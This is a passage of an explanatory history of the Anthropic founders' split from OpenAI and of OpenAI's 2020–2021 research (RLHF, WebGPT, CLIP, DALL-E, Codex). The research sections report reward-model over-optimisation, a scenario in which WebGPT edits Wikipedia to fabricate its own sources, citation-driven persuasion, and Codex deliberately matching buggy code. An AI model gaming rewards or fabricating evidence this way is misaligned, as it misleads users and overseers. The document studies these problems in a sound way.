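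The most serious dispute concerned the charter's merge-and-assist clause, which promised to help a safety-conscious rival that neared AGI first. OpenAI would most likely keep this promise by letting the other project acquire it, so Amodei insisted during the talks over Microsoft's investment that Microsoft have no veto over an acquisition. Altman told him that Microsoft had refused. According to 龙, Amodei was convinced that Altman had either conceded the point to close the deal or never raised it, and had then lied about it.

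The evidence made public so far doesn't settle who was right. Altman's version is plausible, since an investor with $1 billion at stake had good reason to want a say in whether OpenAI handed itself over to a rival. But in either version the promise became weaker, because Microsoft could apparently block the most practical way of keeping it. Amodei had contributed to the charter, so the weakened promise was a reason to leave even if Altman had told the truth.

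Roose also describes a dispute over GPT-3's first customers. During the API's private test, Amodei asked Altman which customers OpenAI had approved, and Altman sent him a list. Amodei later said he had found a second, longer list that Altman had not mentioned. This is weaker evidence of deceit, because customer lists grow during a test and Altman may have sent an out-of-date copy. In 2020 Altman also alarmed Amodei by suggesting that OpenAI give the rapper Kanye West access to GPT-3. Clark, who was responsible for policy, stopped it, so OpenAI's internal checks worked in this case.

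### Rank, credit and the accusation of plotting

Some of the quarrels had little to do with safety. After the researcher Alec Radford laid the groundwork for the GPT models, Brockman wanted to join the project, but Dario Amodei, then research director, wanted to keep him out. Daniela Amodei, who led the project with Radford, offered to give up that role rather than let Brockman join. At a staff meeting, her brother listed the reasons for excluding Brockman, including that Radford did not want to work with him. Radford was mortified, according to the Journal. Altman and Brockman eventually gave in.

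Amodei also felt that he received too little credit. He was angry to learn in 2018 that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him, and annoyed when Brockman discussed the charter on a podcast, though Amodei had contributed more to it. In 2019 he asked to become vice president of research. In an email to the board that November, Altman agreed that Amodei would report directly to him and receive as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. Altman added that Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". The email is the best evidence for the Journal's explanation because it shows that publicity and rank were part of a formal settlement.

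The settlement lasted a few months. In early 2020 Altman called the Amodeis into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send complaints about him to the board, whose members included Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky. The siblings denied it. When Altman said that another senior executive had told him, Daniela brought her into the room, and the executive said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began shouting at him. In the Journal's account, Altman contradicted himself in front of witnesses, which makes this a stronger example than the customer lists. The account does not establish whether anyone had been gathering complaints.

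That March, Altman asked the executives to review one another in writing. Brockman accused Daniela of abusing her power to create bureaucracy and get her way. Altman, who had read the review beforehand, called it "tough but fair". Daniela answered it point by point, and the argument became so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw the review.

A feud would explain the Amodeis' departure better than that of researchers such as Kaplan, who went with them. According to 龙, Kaplan suggested in 2019, when Amodei was thinking of moving to DeepMind, that everyone who cared about safety should start a company together. This was before the worst of the quarrels, and before OpenAI launched the API or licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, so those two decisions cannot have been the original cause, though they may have made the group more determined to leave.

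### The final negotiations

Late in 2020, Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. According to the Journal, Amodei replied that to stay he would have to report directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. Roose reports that he also demanded a veto over new releases for the safety team. Reporting to the board would have given Amodei more power, but someone who distrusted the chief executive would also ask for it. The veto bears more directly on safety. But Amodei expected Altman to refuse it and hoped mainly to force a compromise, so the refusal is weak evidence of how much OpenAI would have conceded on safety.

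The seven were already preparing to leave. In a secret Slack channel named BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", they discussed which researchers to take, where to find money and how many chips they needed, according to 量子位. This does not prove Altman's earlier accusation, which was about complaints to the board.

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that distinguished two types of AI company. A market company tries to improve the world by building and selling products, eventually including AGI. A public-good company does safety research and deals with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He considered OpenAI a market company and thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market. The memo supports OpenAI's statement that the new project would focus less on products, but also shows that Amodei did not intend to give up selling them.

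Daniela Amodei led the talks about the terms of separation, which those involved called "the divorce". 龙 lists the main terms:

- For a few weeks, the new company could hire the OpenAI employees it wanted. After that, neither side would recruit from the other for a year.
- The leavers could take some internal research documents.
- Neither side would disparage the other.

These terms were generous for a future competitor, perhaps because OpenAI expected Anthropic to be a small research laboratory. The parting was less friendly. After Amodei announced the resignations at the December video meeting, Clark typed "I love you all" in the chat. OpenAI then removed all seven from the call, closed their email accounts and locked their laptops remotely.

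### Did the founders speed up the race they warned about?

Critics point out that Anthropic's founders had done as much as anyone to start the race. In 2017 Amodei wrote a 26-page internal paper, *Big Blob of Compute*, which argued that machine intelligence depends mainly on scale. His teams then produced the scaling laws and GPT-3, which gave other companies a reason to build larger models. The founders then created a new competitor. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies. According to 龙, some OpenAI employees share the critics' complaint and privately call the Amodeis hypocrites.

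How much blame the founders deserve depends on what would have happened without them. Radford had begun the GPT models without Amodei, and other laboratories had the money to follow. But the founders' own scaling-law paper showed competitors what they would gain from building larger models.

Anthropic replies that it builds advanced models to "study their safety properties at the technological frontier", which a laboratory with only weak models could not do. It can also cite its decision to hold back Claude in the summer of 2022, when it had a working chatbot and about 50 employees. Some of them feared that a release would push other laboratories to hurry out their own, and Amodei kept it private, as Singh (2026) recounts in *Anthropic*. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Amodei later told Time, "I suspect it was the right thing to do." By waiting, Anthropic gave up the chance to go first,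 which is evidence that the founders meant what they said. But the delay did not prevent the race, and Anthropic introduced Claude to the public in March 2023.

Since then Anthropic has become a very different company from the one its founders planned. Its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and in November it priced its shares at $83 for a stock market listing. Mowshowitz interprets the share filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. This position is consistent, because a pause by one company might only let others take the lead. But every competitor can make the same argument, and OpenAI could have made it in 2020.

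In *Anthropic Is at War With Itself*, Wong (2026) criticised the company for warning about AI's dangers while failing to slow down. In *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, d'Ancona (2026) argued that the company's share sale and the pace of the technology were bringing a catastrophe closer. Anthropic mentioned the risk to human survival only briefly in its share filing, and Mowshowitz thought the company was downplaying both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

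Some of the criticism has come from inside the company. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 with a public warning, and Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, agreed with part of it. Fortune (2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

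Anthropic also relies on its structure to keep its leaders to their stated purpose. According to Anthropic's filing, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the directors. But the seven founders receive 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Amodei, who had wanted a board at OpenAI that could check the chief executive, is Anthropic's chief executive, and the check on him depends partly on the colleagues who left OpenAI with him.

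## What alignment research and new models did OpenAI produce before and after the departures?

In September 2020, three months before Dario Amodei's departure, OpenAI showed that it could train a language model to write summaries that people preferred to human-written ones. It used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and most of the method's developers stayed at OpenAI long enough to try it on whole books in 2021. Others at OpenAI used human feedback to train a model that searched the web. That year OpenAI also introduced a model that wrote computer programs and models that linked text with images. The programming model provided an early measured example of an alignment problem that got worse as models got larger.

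### Learning from human preferences

A model that learns only to imitate human writing will imitate careless writing too, and its training treats an invented fact much like a harmless choice of synonym. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to train for quality as people judge it. Paul Christiano led the team, and Amodei was one of the authors. They used 123,169 posts from Reddit, each with a short summary by the person who wrote the post. They first fine-tuned models of the GPT-3 type to imitate these summaries, and then followed three steps:

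1. **Collect comparisons.** Paid raters read a post and two summaries of it and chose the better one. The summaries came from several versions of the model and from the Reddit users themselves. The team published almost 65,000 of these comparisons.
2. **Train a reward model.** This second model reads a post and a summary and produces a score. Training adjusts it so that the summaries people chose score higher than the ones they rejected.
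3. **Optimise against the reward model.** The language model writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

For a post x, a preferred summary y₁ and a rejected summary y₂, the reward model r learns by minimising

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

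averaged over all comparisons. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns a difference in scores into a probability. If one summary scores 2 points more than another, the reward model is predicting an 88% chance that a person will prefer it. The loss is 0.13 if the person does and 2.13 if not, so confident mistakes cost the most.

In the third step, the language model is trained to maximise

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)].

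Here π_RL is the probability the model in training gives to the summary, and π_SFT is the probability the original, imitating model gave to it. If training has made a summary ten times more likely, the penalty is β × log 10, or about 2.3β. The penalty preserves some variety in the model's writing and keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model saw in training, where its scores are most reliable.

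Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the RLHF models' advantage came from writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their scores by about 5 percentage points, but raters still preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter version's summaries about 65% of the time. The RLHF models also summarized news articles well, although they were trained only on Reddit posts.

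The raters' judgments were fairly reliable. They agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The comparison with imitation was a greater weakness, because many of the Reddit summaries being imitated were poor. The team could not afford an equally large set of carefully written examples, so the study did not show whether imitating good examples would have worked as well as feedback.

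Stiennon and colleagues also tested the effect of optimising too hard by training several models against an early reward model, with stronger and weaker penalties for drifting from the starting model. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, the reward model predicted further gains while people liked the results less, and eventually its scores were inversely related to human preferences. The reward model had been trained on a limited set of summaries and had faults such as a bias towards length. Optimising for ROUGE, an older automatic measure based on the words a summary shares with a human-written one, stopped improving the summaries sooner and at a lower quality than optimising for the reward model.

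OpenAI next used RLHF to train models to follow users' instructions, and released the result, InstructGPT, in January 2022. RLHF later became a standard part of training chatbots.

### The alignment team after Christiano

Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021 but did not join Anthropic. In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session, he said he had left largely to work on "more conceptual/theoretical issues in alignment". That April he launched a nonprofit for this research with *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021).

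Jan Leike joined OpenAI in early 2021 and took over its alignment work. He had spent four years at DeepMind working on human feedback, according to the podcast episode *24* (Filan, 2023). He had also worked with Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown on a 2017 paper about training agents from human preferences. OpenAI's alignment work therefore kept much the same direction under him.

The team wanted to make human feedback work on tasks that people find hard to judge. RLHF depends on a rater who can tell which of two outputs is better. To compare two summaries of a novel, the rater would first have to read it. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid this by dividing the task. Leike and Christiano managed the project, and five of the main researchers from the 2020 study worked on it.

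A simple program cut each book into sections short enough for GPT-3 to read. The model summarised each section, then groups of those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. Each round shortened the text by a factor of five to ten. The raters judged each summary only against the text the model had just read, either a passage from the book or a set of earlier summaries. Without this division, each piece of training data would have cost over 50 times as much.

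For the test, the team chose the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two people read each book, wrote a summary and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and just over 15% a 5. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model, which saw only a short passage, reported a marriage proposal.

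The experiment showed that people can train a model on books they have not read. It was less successful at ensuring good summaries. Mistakes in the early summaries passed into the later ones, and a rater who saw only the summaries could not notice them. The summaries could also miss themes that build up through details too small to mention in any chapter summary. Training on every level of the process did no better than training on only the first part of each book.

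The study also helped answer the question the Reddit experiment had left open. On short passages, a model trained on 10,000 good human summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one trained on 20,000 human summaries. With half as much data, the two methods were about equal. Raters could also make a comparison in a third of the time it took to write a summary.

In 2023 OpenAI put Leike and Ilya Sutskever in charge of a new team to align AI systems much smarter than humans. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, according to the announcement quoted by 80,000 Hours. Leike resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. Christiano returned to OpenAI in September 2026 as a director. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he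 had joined the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's board.

### WebGPT

WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that could search the web and cite what it found. The idea came partly from people who had left OpenAI. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) thank Amodei for suggesting work on factual errors in language models, and Christiano and Beth Barnes for suggesting the project itself.

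The model worked in a text-only browser. At each step it received the question, part of the current page and a summary of its actions so far. It replied with one command, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. It stopped browsing after at most 100 actions and wrote an answer based on the passages it had quoted. The raters could use these passages to check whether a source supported a claim, instead of researching the subject themselves.

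GPT-3 could not use such a browser, so the team first trained it on about 6,000 examples of people answering questions with it. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The team then collected about 21,500 comparisons between answers and used them to train a reward model. The best version of WebGPT generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred its answers 68% of the time to those of a model trained only on the examples. The figure for reinforcement learning was 58%, and combining the two methods was little better than selecting the best answer alone. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning can more easily exploit a reward model's mistakes, a problem that also appeared in the summarisation study.

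Raters preferred WebGPT's answers 56% of the time over those of the people who had provided the examples, and 69% of the time over the most popular Reddit answers. The first figure is better evidence because both sets of answers had references that raters could check, and the people had followed similar instructions. For the Reddit comparison, the team removed WebGPT's references, and many Reddit users had put little effort into their answers.

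TruthfulQA, a harder test, consists of questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. Both scores were higher than GPT-3's but lower than humans'. The second score matters because a model can avoid falsehood by declining to answer. With one prompt, GPT-3 replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions. WebGPT almost always tried to answer, but it sometimes relied on bad sources. For example, when asked about wishes made in dreams, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

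Nakano and colleagues warned that citations could make people trust WebGPT too much. Their training also rewarded references that raters found convincing, even if these gave a one-sided picture. WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions in a question, which was an early sign of this problem. Live web access was another risk, because a model that could fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a source for its own answer, and reinforcement learning would then reward it for doing so. The team considered the immediate danger very low because WebGPT could only search and follow links, but argued that more capable models should need stronger proof of safety before getting web access. Chatbots now routinely search the web and cite their sources.

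### CLIP and DALL-E

In January 2021, OpenAI announced the models CLIP, which judges how well a text fits an image, and DALL-E, which produces an image from a text. The announcement came so soon after the departures that most of the work must have been done before them. Jack Clark, one of those who left, co-wrote the CLIP paper.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying texts. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists similar when an image and a text belong together and dissimilar when they do not. The team used 32,768 pairs at a time, so only 32,768 of about 1.07 billion possible combinations were correct. An earlier design, trained to predict the exact words that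 went with each image, learned about twelve times more slowly.

To classify a picture, a user writes a description for each possible answer, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the closest match. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, CLIP was right 76.2% of the time without training on any of the test's 1.28 million labelled examples. The previous best result without such training was 11.5%. CLIP equalled a well-known 2015 model trained on all of the examples, though the record for models trained this way was by then 88.4%. It did badly at specialised or abstract tasks such as counting objects, recognising tumours and estimating the distance to the nearest car. OpenAI released CLIP's code and trained parameters.

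DALL-E applied GPT-3's approach to images. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) first trained a network to compress an image into a 32 by 32 grid of tokens, each with 8,192 possible values. They then trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 250 million text-image pairs. Each training sequence contained up to 256 text tokens followed by the 1,024 image tokens, and the model learned to predict each token from those before it. Given a user's text, the model generated image tokens, which the first network converted into an image. For most of the published results, the team generated 512 images per caption and used a model like CLIP to choose the best.

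Human judges compared DALL-E's images with those of an earlier system trained on the test's own dataset. They found DALL-E's more realistic 90% of the time and a better match for the caption 93% of the time. Choosing each image from 512 candidates contributed to this result. DALL-E was much worse than specialised systems at drawing particular species of birds, and its image compression lost fine detail. When asked for a hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, it sometimes drew both animals in sweaters.

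OpenAI published the code for compressing images but not the full DALL-E. Two years later, *Food-500 Cap* (2023) still had to use smaller imitations made by others. *Image Generation Models* (2026) describes several later systems with a similar two-stage design. Diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually remove it, then improved image quality considerably, and OpenAI used CLIP in its own diffusion model, DALL-E 2, according to *Zero-Painter* (2024).

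### Codex and GitHub Copilot

GPT-3 could write very simple programs although OpenAI had not trained it to do so. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a set of GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Codex's test loss followed a power law in model size, as the researchers had expected from the scaling laws.

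The team judged programs by running them, because a correct program may not resemble the standard solution. Its test, HumanEval, has 164 problems. Each describes a function, and a program passes if it produces the right results in a set of automatic checks, which average 7.7 per problem. The team wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published ones.

The score pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The team generated n = 200 programs per problem, counted the correct ones, c, and calculated

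pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n, so the fraction is the chance of choosing only wrong ones. If 20 of the 200 programs are correct, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is about 66%.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, 12 billion parameters | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |
| Codex, 300 million parameters | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% |
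| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 11.6% | 15.7% | 27.7% |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | 6.4% | 11.3% | 21.4% |

GPT-3 solved none of the problems on the first attempt. GPT-J and GPT-Neo, from other developers, had trained on text that included some code. A Codex model with a twentieth of GPT-J's parameters did better than GPT-J, so training on code mattered more than size.

The results for 100 attempts exaggerate how useful Codex was, because a programmer usually has no ready-made checks to pick out the correct program. Chen and colleagues measured the difference with Codex-S, a version they trained further on correct functions. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt, and 77.5% when checks picked out a correct program from 100 attempts. When the team instead chose the program that the model gave the highest average probability per token, Codex-S solved 44.5%. Codex also had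 trouble with long instructions. Each additional step in a chain of simple operations cut its success rate by a factor of two to three.

Codex wrote worse code when its prompt contained code with subtle bugs. This weakness was especially important because a separate version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types, and programmers' existing code often contains mistakes. To test the effect, the Codex team put three solved problems before a new one and compared prompts with correct solutions to prompts with subtly buggy ones. The drop in code quality after buggy examples was larger for bigger models. An instruction to write correct code despite the earlier bugs helped only a little.

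Chen and colleagues called this misalignment, meaning that a model could do what the user wants, and could tell what that is, but does something else. Codex could write better code, because it did so after correct examples. The evidence that it could tell what the user wanted is weaker, because the team only assumed that a little extra training would teach it to recognise the instruction. The bugs might also have confused the model, though the team thought this unlikely because GitHub is full of similar mistakes. Whether or not this counts as misalignment, a program trained to continue a text would be expected to behave this way, and a larger model is better at matching the text it continues. The result supports Amodei's belief that more compute alone would not make models do what people want. The paper lists him, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish as authors from Anthropic, though they had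 done the work at OpenAI.

The team suggested removing bad code from the training data and using RLHF to reward correct and helpful programs. A later OpenAI code model raised the first-attempt score on HumanEval to 47.0%, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023). OpenAI has since reused the name Codex for an agent that works on whole software projects.
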